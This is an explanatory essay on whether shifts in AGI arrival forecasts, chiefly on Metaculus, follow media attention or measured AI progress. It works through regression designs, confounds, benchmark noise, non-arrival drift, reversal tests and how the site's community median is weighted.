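# Do AGI forecasts follow media attention or measured AI progress? Tests, confounds and findings

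## The question and the forecasts it concerns

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do it. Definitions vary and there is no settled test for it, but thousands of people have predicted when it will arrive, including AI researchers, company executives and amateur forecasters. Since 2020 the predicted dates have moved much closer. This may be because AI systems improved faster than people had expected, or because people were talking about AI more. Statistics can partly distinguish these explanations.

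The best-known case comes from Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts of future events, which anyone can enter. According to *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, the Metaculus estimate for AGI fell from 50 years away to five years away in four years. Four years of that fall would have happened even if the forecast date had stayed the same. The date itself moved about 40 years earlier, from roughly 2070 to roughly 2030.

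Other groups brought their dates forward too. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, compare surveys of AI researchers from 2022 and 2023. The median respondent's date for a 50% chance of machines outperforming humans at every task moved from 2060 to 2047. The equivalent date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116, so the date depends far more on the question's wording than on a year of news.

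### The two Metaculus questions

Metaculus has run two AGI questions since 2020, and people quote either one as "the Metaculus forecast". A user of the site, Anthony (2020), opened the easier one, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, on 18 January 2020. An early copy, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, shows its original, grander title. To meet the criteria, a single software system must pass a Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize and score 90% on Winograd schemas, short puzzles about what a pronoun refers to. It must also match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from images of the pages, and learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge well enough to explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of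 less than 100 hours of play.

The harder question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), opened on 23 August 2020. It requires a system to pass a two-hour Turing test in text, images and audio, with judges who are trying to identify the machine, and to assemble a 1:8 scale model Ferrari from written instructions. The system must also average 90% on a large set of questions from many fields compiled by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, with at least 75% in every subject, and solve 90% of the interview-level programming problems in the APPS benchmark with its first answer. *When will the first general AI system be devised* on Manifold, a prediction market, reproduces these criteria.

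These details affect how to interpret a change in the forecast. 80,000 Hours considers the harder definition too strict because it requires robotics, and too lax because it requires neither long stretches of independent work nor new scientific insight. A setback in robotics could therefore make the forecast date later even in a month when every language benchmark improved. The wording has also changed, and a February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* keeps the 90% average but no longer includes the 75% minimum for each subject. A looser criterion should make the date earlier even if nobody has changed their mind about AI, though the effect may be tiny because the model car requirement is probably harder to meet.

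Forecasts on the easier question moved most abruptly. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the median was 2050 in early 2020, October 2042 some time later, and January 2026 about a year after that. January 2026 has passed and the question is still open. A median forecast gives the event an even chance of happening by that date, so one miss does not discredit it. The table gives the medians on both questions for the dates with available figures. Each is the middle forecast among the forecasting site's users, with more weight on recent entries.

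| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | First general AI system | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | — | The Decoder |
| 2020 | — | about 2070 | Sarma and colleagues |
| 22 February 2025 | — | April 2030 | Metaculus |
| 9 August 2025 | — | July 2032 | Metaculus |
| 30 October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 | Anthony's question page |
| 26 February 2026 | — | April 2033 | Longterm Wiki |
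| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 | Metaculus |

The forecasts have moved later as well as earlier. Between February and October 2025, the median date on the harder question shifted more than three years later, and by October 2026 most of that shift had reversed. These reversals are useful for identifying causes because attention to AI and the measured abilities of AI systems have both risen since 2020, so either could explain a steady move towards earlier dates. Some of the movement may come from new forecasters, as the number on the harder question rose from 1,499 in February 2025 to 1,741 that August. The users also do not agree closely. In October 2026, the middle half of the Metaculus distribution still ran from March 2028 to October 2036.

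Small groups of named forecasters have also revised their dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues wrote that they all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather keep only its automated researchers than only the best human ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given even odds of that happening before 2029. Their milestone differs from those in both Metaculus questions, so their dates do not belong in the same series.

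### Hype or evidence

*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) argues that shifting AGI timelines often reflect funding cycles, competition between companies and the need to appear to be leading the race. "Deep hype" is his term for promises about a future so distant and undefined that nobody can check them now. Because their due date is vague and can move, these promises can hold money and attention for much longer than ordinary product hype, which tends to fade when the product disappoints. On this account, executives gain from predicting AGI soon enough to justify investment today but far enough off that nobody can hold them to it.

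Belsunces Gonçalves's evidence is a series of public statements. In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028. In late 2024, Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke of superintelligence in "a few thousand days", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026. Demis Hassabis of DeepMind named 2030 in June 2025. These statements mostly come from different people speaking once each, about slightly different targets, so they show disagreement more clearly than they show any change in a person's forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves's argument is theoretical, and he does not compare the dates of the statements with those of funding rounds.

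He does not discuss Metaculus either, and most of its users presumably have no company to finance. His argument applies to them only if the executives' claims reach forecasters through the press and move them more than the content of the claims warrants. Sarma and colleagues point out that people with stakes in AI companies may also try to shift prices on prediction markets directly, which is easier when trading on distant events is thin.

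On the whole, Sarma and colleagues at the policy research organisation RAND read the revisions to AGI forecasts as a response to evidence. They note that expert surveys, crowd forecasts and models based on computing power have all moved towards earlier dates, and argue that agreement between independent methods strengthens the signal. They consider the direction of movement a robust signal and any specific year a weak one. Their warmest praise is for a revision towards a later date. They count Kokotajlo's move from about 2027 to about 2030, made in late 2025, among the "healthy signs of a forecasting community that updates on evidence".

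That is an interpretation of the revisions, and RAND's review does not test it. Agreement between independent methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. The review itself notes that forecasters and AI laboratories share social networks and incentives, so their errors may be correlated. If everyone reads the same headlines, hype would also produce agreement between methods.

A forecasting error by AI researchers provides more specific support. In the 2022 survey they expected AI to write simple Python code in about 2027, and a year later in 2025. 80,000 Hours observes that systems may already have met the condition in 2023 and certainly did by 2024. AI had visibly progressed faster than the earlier forecast allowed for, so the researchers were right to shorten it.

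Benjamin Todd, who wrote that review, later compared forecasts with 18 months of progress in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). He concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little, especially superforecasters (people with strong records on geopolitical questions). Only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly. This counts against the idea that hype had inflated expectations generally, but it is weaker evidence about why forecasts change. Someone who moves a forecast earlier because of a sensational magazine cover can still end up nearer the truth, if the original forecast was far too late. A test of hype therefore has to address whether evidence changed the forecasts, which is a separate question from whether they were accurate.

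### What would count as hype

If hype drives AGI forecasts, changes in the forecasts should follow attention more closely than measured progress. Attention means how much the public, the press or investors focus on AI in a given period, which can be measured by searches, articles or investment news. Measured progress means change in a measure of what AI systems can do, such as a benchmark score. Only unexpected progress should matter, since a forecaster who foresaw an improvement has no reason to revise the forecast when it comes.

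Media attention partly reflects AI progress, since newspapers cover the release of a much better model. A forecaster who learns of the model from a newspaper and moves her AGI date earlier has responded to evidence, even though she does so during a burst of coverage. A forecast is therefore "hype-driven" here to the extent that it moves with media attention by more than the information about AI progress in the coverage justifies.

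Defined this way, the claim can turn out false. It predicts that, among weeks in which AI systems improved by the same unexpected amount, forecasts move more when AI gets heavy news coverage than when it gets little. If they don't, and the data are good enough to reveal any important difference, then the forecasts are not hype-driven. Without such a condition, the claim would be hard to refute, because a believer in deep hype could interpret a shorter timeline as a new promise and a longer one as a postponed promise.

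### The statistics in one example

The usual way to compare like weeks with like is a regression, although nobody appears to have published the full one for AGI forecasts. A regression finds the formula that best predicts one quantity from others. Suppose a shopkeeper wonders whether talk about rain on the local radio sells umbrellas. For 100 days she writes down how many umbrellas she sold, how often the radio mentioned rain and how many millimetres fell. (All the figures here are invented.) She then fits the formula

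sales = a + b × mentions + c × rainfall + error

by choosing the values of a, b and c that make the squared errors add up to as little as possible. The numbers b and c are coefficients. Each gives the change in sales that goes with one more unit of its quantity while the other stays the same.

If she leaves rainfall out, b might be 2, meaning that she sells two more umbrellas for each extra mention. But presenters talk about rain because it is raining. If she adds rainfall to the formula as a control variable, b measures how many more umbrellas she sells per extra mention on equally wet days. If b then drops to 0.3, rainfall explains most of the apparent effect of radio mentions.

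A hundred days is a small sample, and another hundred would give a slightly different estimate. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty. Her 95% interval for b might run from −0.4 to 1.0. If she repeated the exercise on many new sets of days, and the method's assumptions held, about 95 in 100 of the intervals would contain the true coefficient. Her interval includes both 0 and 1, so she cannot rule out that radio talk has no effect on umbrella sales, or that each mention sells one more umbrella. An interval from −0.05 to 0.05 would let her say that radio talk hardly matters, which is a much stronger result than failing to find an effect.

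For AGI, the change in the forecast corresponds to umbrella sales, attention to radio mentions, and unexpected progress to rain. A negative change means an earlier date, so under the hype reading, the coefficient on attention should be negative even after controlling for progress. Article counts and benchmark points have different units, so comparing their effects requires rescaling each by how much it usually varies from week to week.

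The shopkeeper's estimate could still go wrong in two ways that also matter for AGI forecasts. If the radio mentions rain only on wet days, and always in proportion to the rainfall, she has no dry days with a lot of rain talk to learn from, so her interval will be very wide. If her rain gauge is faulty, mentions will act as a proxy for the rain it missed, and b will be positive even if talk has no effect on sales. Benchmarks are imperfect measures of AI progress, so a coefficient on attention can differ from zero because journalists noticed real improvements that the benchmarks missed.

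## What hype and evidence each predict

For AGI forecasts, the shopkeeper's formula becomes

revision = a + b × capability surprise + c × attention + error

The revision covers some period, say a month, and is negative when the forecast date moves earlier. Capability surprise is that month's measured progress minus the progress forecasters already expected. If the analyst measures attention relative to its average, a is the expected revision in a month with average coverage and no surprise. The error includes everything else that moves a forecast, such as new people joining the site.

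If forecasters respond only to evidence, b is negative and c is zero. If they respond only to hype, b is zero and c is negative, so their forecast dates move earlier in months of heavy coverage whether or not AI systems did better than expected. If they respond to both, b and c are both negative. A positive c is also possible, since a month of headlines about an AI bubble could push the dates later.

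No theory fixes how large b should be. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI will arrive when a benchmark index is 60 points above today's level, and she expects it to rise 15 points a year, so her date is four years away. (These figures are invented, as are those in the worked examples below.) Over the next year the index gains 20 points, a surprise of 5, which leaves 40 to go. If she still expects 15 points a year, the rest will take two years and eight months instead of three years, and her date moves four months earlier. If she concludes that 20 points a year is the new pace, the rest will take two years, and her date moves a year earlier. Both are sensible responses to the same surprise, so a large b does not show that people overreact to evidence.

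### Surprise and raw progress

If the index had risen by 15 points, as she expected, the forecaster would have had no reason to change her date. At 15 points a year, the remaining 45 would take three more years, ending on the date she named at the start. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023 − 2026* states the general principle that people who update by the rules of probability shouldn't be able to predict which direction they will update. If she knew in January that December's score would make her bring the date forward, she should bring it forward in January.

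An analyst who puts raw progress into the formula instead of surprise can therefore mistake a forecaster who responds only to surprising progress for one driven by hype. Raw progress includes an expected part, which varies from month to month because people often know roughly when a big release is coming. This part doesn't move her forecasts, so including it shrinks b, the coefficient on progress. If newspapers react mainly to surprises, coverage will track surprise better than raw progress does, and c, the coefficient on coverage, will be negative even though coverage has no effect on her. If newspapers cover every gain equally, expected or not, coverage adds no information beyond raw progress, so c stays at zero and only b shrinks, which makes her seem slow to respond to progress.

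### How forecasts move when nothing happens

A forecast date can also move without any news. Suppose someone thinks in January 2026 that AGI, if it has not arrived yet, has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The chance that it is still absent after n years is 0.9 to the power n, which falls to a half after about 6.6 years, so her median date is in the middle of 2032. If a year passes without AGI and she still thinks the yearly chance is 10%, her median is again 6.6 years away, in the middle of 2033. This non-arrival drift moves her date later by one day per day, although she has learned nothing that changed her view of AI.

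A forecaster who is certain of a date has no drift. If she thinks AGI needs one particular computer, due to start work on 1 July 2032, she will give that date until it comes. Most forecasts fall between these cases. The general quantity is the median residual lifetime. For things that wear out or die, *reslife* (2023), which describes a software package for survival analysis, defines this as the further time until half of those still going at a given age have failed. For AGI, the analyst takes the forecaster's old probability distribution, removes the dates that have passed, and finds the median of what remains.

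The speed of the drift follows from this. Each day without AGI removes that day's probability from the early side of the distribution. To have equal amounts on both sides again, the median must pass over half as much probability as the day removed. So

drift in days per day = probability of arrival today ÷ (2 × probability of arrival on the median date)

If a forecaster gives AGI a constant yearly chance of arriving, she considers arrival on her median date half as probable as arrival today, because there is an even chance that AGI will have come before then. Her median date then moves later by exactly one day for each day that passes without AGI. If she instead spreads her probability evenly over the next ten years, arrival is equally probable on both dates, and her median date moves later by half a day per day.

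Drift can also exceed one day per day if people treat each year of failure as evidence that AGI is hard. Laplace's rule, a formula for the chance of something that has never happened, puts the chance of success after n failures at 1 in n + 2. Epoch AI, a research institute, illustrates the rule by counting from 1956, when the Dartmouth conference launched AI as a field, which gives 65 failed years by 2021. The rule gives a chance of 1 in 67 for the next year and even odds of success within 66 years. After one more failure it gives even odds within 67 years, so the date for even odds moves two years later in one year. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, found severe problems with applying Laplace's rule to AGI and proposed a family of more general rules, which also take into account the failure to develop AGI so far.

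Forecast dates can therefore move later without any bad news about AI. 80,000 Hours reports that the Metaculus dates for a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI each moved two years later in the year to February 2026. (The two February readings in the table above put the shift in the median at three years.) If forecasters believed in a constant yearly chance of AGI, the passage of time alone would explain one year of that shift. An honest forecaster with that belief would keep moving the date later, so a receding date is not enough to show the hype that Belsunces Gonçalves describes, in which promoters keep investment and attention fixed on an "ever-receding technological horizon".

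Good forecasters shouldn't be able to predict their own updates, but their forecasts can still decline steadily while an event fails to happen. A reader's comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, an analysis of about 1,000 Metaculus questions, gives an example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and the question is whether a 0 will come up within ten days. The probability starts at about 65%. If no 0 appears, it falls to 61% after one day, 41% after five and 10% after nine. Before the first roll, there is a 10% chance that the forecast will jump to 100% and a 90% chance that it will fall to 61%, which average out to the original 65%. The decline is predictable only for someone who already knows that the rolls failed. All the data on AGI forecasts come from days on which AGI did not arrive, so they contain the small declines but no jump to 100%.

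### Which way the causes run

Even with the right baseline and a good measure of surprise, the meaning of c depends on what causes what. In *A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls*, Cinelli, Forney and Pearl (2020) use causal diagrams to work out when adding a variable to a regression helps and when it hurts. The table applies their approach to four ways attention, evidence and forecasts might be connected, assuming in each case that nobody overreacts.

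| What happens | Diagram | Coefficients without any hype |
|---|---|---|
| Releases cause both coverage and revisions | surprise → attention; surprise → revision | b correct, c zero |
| The press informs forecasters | surprise → attention → revision | b zero, c negative |
| Forecasts make news | surprise → revision → attention | b distorted, c not zero |
| Money speeds up progress | investment → attention; investment → revision | b correct, c negative |

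When a company releases a surprisingly good model, newspapers write about it and forecasters who try it change their minds. If the formula left out surprise, coverage would appear to cause the changed forecasts. Including surprise solves this because it is a common cause of both. Controlling for attention does not bias b here, but it makes the estimate less precise because surprise and coverage rise together.

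Many forecasters presumably read about new models instead of testing them, so evidence changes their forecasts through media coverage. Cinelli and colleagues warn against controlling for a variable that carries an effect in this way, because doing so blocks the effect the analyst wants to measure. Controlling for coverage here reduces b to zero and shifts the whole response to evidence into c, which is the same pattern that pure hype would produce.

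A reader can move her AGI date in response to coverage without being driven by hype. Suppose each unit of true surprise justifies moving the date one month earlier, and surprise varies from month to month with a variance of 1 (variance is the average squared distance from the mean). Coverage equals surprise plus journalistic noise with a variance of 0.25. A reader who sees only the coverage knows that a fifth of its variance is noise, so her best guess of the surprise is 0.8 times the coverage. Her c will therefore be −0.8, and only a response larger than 0.8 would go beyond the information in the coverage.

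She will also move her date somewhat in months when journalists got excited without good reason, because she cannot tell those months from the others. Hype implies a negative c, but her behavior can produce one too, so an analyst can infer hype from a negative c only by knowing how informative the coverage was.

Forecasts can also cause media attention. According to a summary in Longterm Wiki, the AI Futures Project, the group of Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, published a post in January 2026 correcting press misreports of its updated timelines and wrote that its members had never been confident of AGI in 2027. In a case like this, the revision causes the attention, and c measures how journalists respond to forecasts. It can be positive or negative, since a move to a later date can also make headlines.

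Controlling for an effect of the outcome generally also distorts the estimate of b. Cinelli and colleagues point out an exception: if surprise has no effect on revisions, the estimate remains zero. The regression can then still show whether evidence matters, but not how much. The exception fails if surprises also attract coverage directly, as they surely do. Using only attention from before each revision works better, unless news of the revision gets out early.

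Investment news is harder to classify. Sarma and colleagues list computing power and capital investment among the signals of when AGI will come, but caution that computing power is necessary but not sufficient and that markets can be irrational. A report of a huge data-centre deal counts as attention, but forecasters can also learn from it that there will be more computing power in two years. This month's benchmark results don't contain that information, so c can be negative even if the benchmarks are perfect. Belsunces Gonçalves takes timelines that follow funding cycles as a sign of hype, but the same pattern would appear if forecasters correctly expected money to speed up research. That expectation could be correct even in a bubble, because the money still buys computers.

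An analyst can add investment to the formula, in dollars or computing power, so that c reflects only the remaining attention. But surprising results also help companies raise money. Where they do, investment is partly a consequence of the surprise, so controlling for it, or for news about it, hides some of the effect of evidence. All four arrangements probably operate at once, and the regression can't show how much each contributes, so the analyst has to justify the choice of diagram on other grounds.

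### How a noisy benchmark imitates hype

A noisy benchmark can mislead in the same way as the shopkeeper's faulty rain gauge, even in the simplest arrangement, where releases cause both coverage and revisions. Suppose a forecaster never reads the press. She reacts only to true surprise, which again has a variance of 1, and moves her date one month earlier for each unit of it. The benchmark measures true surprise with added noise of variance 1, while attention tracks it with added noise of variance only 0.25, perhaps because journalists talk to people who use the new systems for work. The two noise terms are independent of each other and of the surprise.

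The regression finds the combination of benchmark and attention that comes closest to reproducing her revisions. The benchmark's total variance is 2 and attention's is 1.25. The covariance between them, which measures how far they move together, is 1, and so is the covariance of each with the true surprise. If B and C are the weights on the benchmark and on attention, least squares requires that

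2B + C = 1

B + 1.25C = 1

The solution is B = 1/6 and C = 4/6, so the estimates are b = −1/6 and c = −4/6, when the true values are −1 and 0. Attention appears to have four times the effect of evidence, even though this forecaster never reads the news. Attention still appears to have the larger effect after rescaling by how much each variable usually fluctuates. A typical fluctuation in attention goes with a movement of about 0.75 months in the forecast, compared with about 0.24 months for a typical fluctuation in the benchmark.

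Each weight is inversely proportional to the noise variance of its measure, so the benchmark, with four times the noise variance of attention, gets a quarter of attention's weight. An analyst who finds this pattern in real data could explain it by hype or by a benchmark with four times the noise variance of press attention. If both noise variances were 0.25, each weight would be 4/9. Attention's weight would be zero only if the benchmark had no noise.

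*Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) gives formulas that show why adding attention shrinks b so much. With the benchmark alone in the regression, b would be −1/2, because half of the benchmark's variance is real surprise. When attention is added, b reflects only the part of the surprise that attention does not predict. That part has a variance of 0.2, so b shrinks to −0.2 ÷ (0.2 + 1), or −1/6.

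More data do not solve the problem. In *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, Westfall and Yarkoni (2016) simulated 120 summer days on which heat increased both ice-cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Controlling for recorded temperature removed the link between ice cream and deaths, but controlling for people's ratings of how hot it felt, a noisy measure of temperature, left a correlation of 0.33. A false link appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions of the simulation.

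Larger samples made such errors more frequent because they made the leftover correlation easier to detect. In one set-up, with weak correlations and 30,000 observations, the false finding appeared 76% of the time, compared with the 5% that researchers normally accept. The rate was highest for measures of moderate quality, in which 30% to 70% of the variance was real. The imaginary benchmark above, at 50%, is in the middle of that range. Small samples reduce these errors only by making everything harder to detect, including a real effect of hype.

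Westfall and Yarkoni recommend structural equation models, which explicitly account for noise in each measure but need an estimate of its size. The correlation between two benchmarks with independent errors could provide that estimate. If each had a noise variance of 1, as in the example, their correlation would be 0.5. But benchmarks often test similar skills in similar ways, so they may miss the same improvements. This would raise their correlation and make both look more accurate than they are.

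Noise in the measure of attention has the opposite effect. If forecasters follow a few podcasts and the analyst counts newspaper articles, the estimate of c will be too close to zero, and the analyst can miss a real effect of hype.

### The reversal test

Later revisions to the forecast provide a different kind of evidence. Suppose the reader who sees only coverage moves her date earlier by w months for each unit of it. Some months later, she learns the true surprise and corrects her forecast, moving her date later by w × coverage − surprise months. Regressing this second revision on the earlier coverage gives a coefficient of w − 0.8.

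A reader who believes every headline has a w of 1 and a coefficient of +0.2, so after heavy coverage her date tends to move back later. This is a reversal, and it indicates overreaction. A cautious reader with a w of 0.5 has a coefficient of −0.3. Her date continues to move earlier, because she responded too little at first. The sensible reader's coefficient is zero. The test can therefore distinguish her from a reader driven by hype, although both have a negative c in the original regression. For real forecasts the formula is

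later revision = d + e × earlier attention + error

where a positive e means reversal and a negative e means continuation. Researchers have reported such reversals in stock prices.

The general method comes from economists' work on forecast efficiency. In *Forecasting Efficiency*, Nordhaus (1987) calls a forecast weakly efficient if it makes full use of all past forecasts, in which case revisions should not correlate with earlier ones. Nordhaus and Durlauf, in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, likewise show that a rational forecaster's successive adjustments should fluctuate randomly. Nordhaus (1987) ran 51 tests on forecasts of the economy, energy consumption and oil prices, and 50 showed a positive correlation. These forecasters tended to keep revising in the same direction, so it is reasonable to expect AGI forecasters to do the same. In the working-paper version,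 Nordhaus (1985) explains that he studied successive forecasts of the same event, while most earlier work used forecasts of different events, and that this can make the test more powerful. Comparing forecasts of the same event suits AGI, which is a single event with a long record of revisions.

Coibion and Gorodnichenko (2015), in *Information Rigidity and the Expectations Formation Process*, compare forecast revisions with the forecasters' eventual errors. If the average forecast has just risen and still turns out too low, the group responded too slowly. They found pervasive evidence of slow responses among professional forecasters and others, in the United States and elsewhere. Nobody can calculate the error of an AGI forecast yet, so the reversal test has to use a later forecast in place of the outcome.

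Ordinary noise can also look like reversal. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* found that forecasts on yes-or-no questions tended to fall the day after they rose. The effect was greatest on questions with few predictions, which suggests that stray entries had moved the median and later ones moved it back. The largest questions showed slight momentum instead, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 from one day to the next and none over two days. The author had little confidence that this momentum would hold for any particular question. This noise is a reason to regress later revisions on attention rather than on earlier revisions, and to compare months instead of days.

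Non-arrival drift causes a similar confusion. Suppose a burst of coverage moves a forecaster's date three months earlier, and the next three months bring no news. If the forecaster believes AGI has a constant chance of arriving each year, the date will drift three months later over that period, which looks like a complete reversal. With many ordinary months in the data, d accounts for the drift, but a study of a single episode has to subtract it explicitly.

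Continuation can occur without anyone being slow to change their mind. *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* quotes a possible explanation from the blogger Scott Alexander. If many people predict 80% before some event and newcomers predict 10% afterwards, the average falls a little each day as newcomers arrive, even if nobody revises a forecast. Metaculus gives recent entries extra weight, which should reduce this effect but may not remove it.

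Even a clean result would leave room for doubt until AGI arrives. Forecasts may reverse because of real bad news, such as a disappointing next model, in which case forecasters could have been right to move both times. Good and bad news should roughly cancel over hundreds of episodes, but there have been only a handful of big bursts of attention to AI. The lack of a reversal doesn't prove good judgement either. If one burst of coverage leads to another, hype will keep moving forecast dates earlier, which will look like people slowly absorbing evidence.

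AGI's arrival would be of limited help, because it would provide only one outcome against which to judge every forecast revision, whatever prompted it.

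## How forecasts, attention and progress are measured

To run either test, an analyst needs to know how far AGI forecasts moved in each period, how much attention AI got, and how far AI systems beat expectations. All three are hard to measure because Metaculus calculates its median from entries of very different ages, Google rescales its search figures for each request, and the organisations that test AI systems revise their old results. Each of these practices can cause movements in the data that are unrelated to hype or evidence.

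### How Metaculus calculates the median

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each user, leaves out bots, and ranks the rest from oldest to newest. Newer forecasts count for more: the weight of the nth forecast grows in proportion to e^√n, where e is about 2.718. The community median is the date with half of the total weight on either side. (Users actually enter whole probability distributions, but single dates are enough for the examples here.)

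On a question with N forecasters, a forecast's weight falls by about 40% for every √N places it is behind the newest one. The harder AGI question had 1,741 forecasters in August 2025, so √N was about 42. By this formula, the newest 42 forecasts held about 40% of the weight and the newest 56 held half. If 42 people all entered dates much earlier than everyone else's, the median would move to roughly the 16th percentile of the older forecasts. This explains Metaculus's rule of thumb that about √N people must make new predictions to change the community forecast substantially.

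With these weights, 1,741 forecasts average out individual quirks only about as well as 160 equally weighted forecasts would.

The median forecast can be slow to respond to news. Between the February and August readings of 2025, the number of forecasters on the harder question grew by 242 in 168 days, or 1.4 a day. At that rate, new forecasters alone would add about 42 forecasts in a month. Existing users who revise their forecasts shorten the delay, but it could still last longer than the news story. A regression should therefore include attention from the preceding weeks as well as from the same week.

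Old forecasts can remain active on Metaculus for years. The site withdraws a forecast once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user confirms it or has changed that setting. On a question due to stay open for 30 years, that takes three years.

### Newcomers and changed minds

A community forecast can change because forecasters join or leave, even if nobody changes their mind. This is called a composition effect. Metaculus's help pages include an example in which Alex gives an event an 80% chance and Bailey gives it 60%, so the community forecast is 70%. Cedar then joins with 20%, which lowers the community forecast to 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it falls to 50%.

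Real revisions usually mix the two. Suppose five people, with equal weights, expect AGI in 2029, 2032, 2036, 2040 and 2050, for a median of 2036. Over the next month, the person who said 2036 moves to 2034, and four newcomers who have just seen a documentary about AI enter 2028, 2028, 2029 and 2031. The median of all nine forecasts is 2031. The website shows a revision of five years, but the median of the original five people moved by only two, and the newcomers account for the other three.

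This split depends on the order of the calculation. If the analyst adds the newcomers first, the median moves from 2036 to 2031, and the changed mind then has no effect. Reporting the two-year change among people who forecast on both dates is safer because it measures changed minds directly, but it requires the individual forecasts, which can't be recovered from the public median.

Because the median gives recent forecasts more weight, it can move even when no one joins or changes their forecast. A user who confirms an old forecast without altering it moves to the front of the ranking and regains full weight. If heavy coverage prompts mainly the users who expect AGI soonest to do this, the median will move earlier.

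Changes in who is forecasting could have a large effect on the published forecast. If none of the earlier forecasters had updated their entries between February and August 2025, the 242 newcomers would have held about 95% of the weight by August. Many surely did update, so the real share was smaller, but newcomers may still account for some of the forecast's move from April 2030 to July 2032 over that period. An influx of forecasters in April 2022 raises the same problem. If attention attracts people who expect AGI sooner, it can pull the published forecast earlier without changing any individual's forecast.

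A group's median forecast can also stay the same when some members change their forecasts. If three people expect AGI in 2028, 2032 and 2040, and then change to 2026, 2032 and 2033, two of them now expect it earlier, but the median is still 2032.

*Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?*, a forum post, compares the two AGI questions. Their medians were 57 months apart, but the forecast on a direct question about the gap between weak AGI and a much stronger system was only 26 months. One commenter points out that the difference between two medians need not equal the median of people's individual differences, even if the same people answer every question consistently. Others suggest that different people forecast on each question, and that some forget to update. An analyst therefore can't rely on subtracting one AGI forecast from the other to cancel out whatever affects both.

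### Median dates and fixed years

A forecast can be summarised as a median date or as the probability of AGI by a fixed year, and the same change of view can affect the two very differently. In the table, a hypothetical forecaster believes in a constant yearly chance of AGI and raises it by half.

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median, in years from now | Chance of AGI within ten years |
|---|---|---|
| From 2% to 3% | From 34.3 to 22.8 | From 18% to 26% |
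| From 10% to 15% | From 6.6 to 4.3 | From 65% to 80% |
| From 20% to 30% | From 3.1 to 1.9 | From 89% to 97% |

The median moves more than 11 years earlier in the top row and about 1 year earlier in the bottom row. In 2020, when the Metaculus medians were decades away, a modest change in forecasters' views could shift them by a decade. A regression on revisions in years would therefore depend mostly on the first few years of data. Using the percentage change in the time remaining largely fixes this, since that time falls by between 34% and 38% in every row.

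The probability of AGI by a fixed year has a different advantage. A forecaster who follows the rules of probability expects it to stay the same on average, as the reversal test assumes. A median date lacks this property. Suppose she puts 60% on AGI arriving in 2030 and 40% on 2050, so her median is 2030. Tomorrow's test result will either raise the 60% to 80% or lower it to 40%, with equal chances. The average is still 60%, but her median will be either 2030 or 2050, which average 2040. She should therefore expect her median to move later, even though she follows the rules of probability. A comment on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* makes the same point about log-odds, a common way of rescaling probabilities.

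Fixed-year probabilities have problems too. They fall as the deadline approaches without AGI, and they barely move once they are near 0% or 100%. Since Metaculus shows the full distribution, an analyst can calculate both measures from the same forecasts and check whether the result depends on which one is used.

### Daily or monthly data

The harder question has been open for about 75 months, or more than 2,200 days. Daily data provide about 30 times as many observations as monthly data, but most of the extra observations add little information.

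In the test of about 1,000 yes-or-no questions described earlier, daily changes mostly reversed, but the largest questions showed slight momentum. On those, the correlation between one day's change and the next was about 0.1, which means a day's change explained only about 1% of the variance in the next day's. The author estimated the correlation by eye from a chart. The AGI questions are also large, so they may show the same momentum. But they ask for dates rather than yes-or-no answers, and the result may not carry over.

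Daily reversals would only make the estimates less precise if they were unrelated to the news, but they could be mistaken for hype if they coincided with attention. For example, a dramatic headline might bring a few visitors who enter careless forecasts, and regular users might pull the median back over the next few days. The median would move with attention and then reverse, as it would if hype drove the forecasts, even though no regular forecaster had reacted to the headline. Momentum can make confidence intervals too narrow, because a standard regression treats movements on successive days as independent evidence even when the same news caused both.

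Using weekly or monthly changes reduces both problems. This loses less information than the drop in observations suggests, because the period contains the same number of major AI releases whether it is divided into 2,200 days or 75 months.

### Searches, articles and money

Researchers have several ways to measure attention to AI. The table compares the most obvious ones.

| Measure | What it counts | How it drifts | Whose attention |
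|---|---|---|---|
| Google Trends | A term's share of a sample of searches, scaled from 0 to 100 | Old values shrink after a new peak, and samples differ | The public's |
| GDELT | Online news articles that match a query | The mix of news sites changes | The press's |
| Wikipedia page views | Visits to chosen articles | Chatbots and search summaries replace some visits | Curious members of the public |
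| Investment news | Deals, dollars, or articles about them | Typical deals get bigger, and the press reports some more than once | Investors' and the business press's |

Google Trends reports relative search interest, not the number of searches. Google samples searches, divides those for a term by all searches from the same place and period, and sets the highest point in the requested range to 100. Metaculus once voided a question about the Google Trends index for Substack, a newsletter platform, because the answer depended on the date range, which the question had not specified.

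Rescaling can hide earlier changes in search interest. Suppose two neighbouring weeks in 2021 score 48 and 60. If searches later reach 25 times the old peak, the same weeks score 1.9 and 2.4, and Google rounds both to 2. An analyst can avoid this by downloading short, overlapping periods and joining them, and can reduce sampling noise by averaging several downloads.

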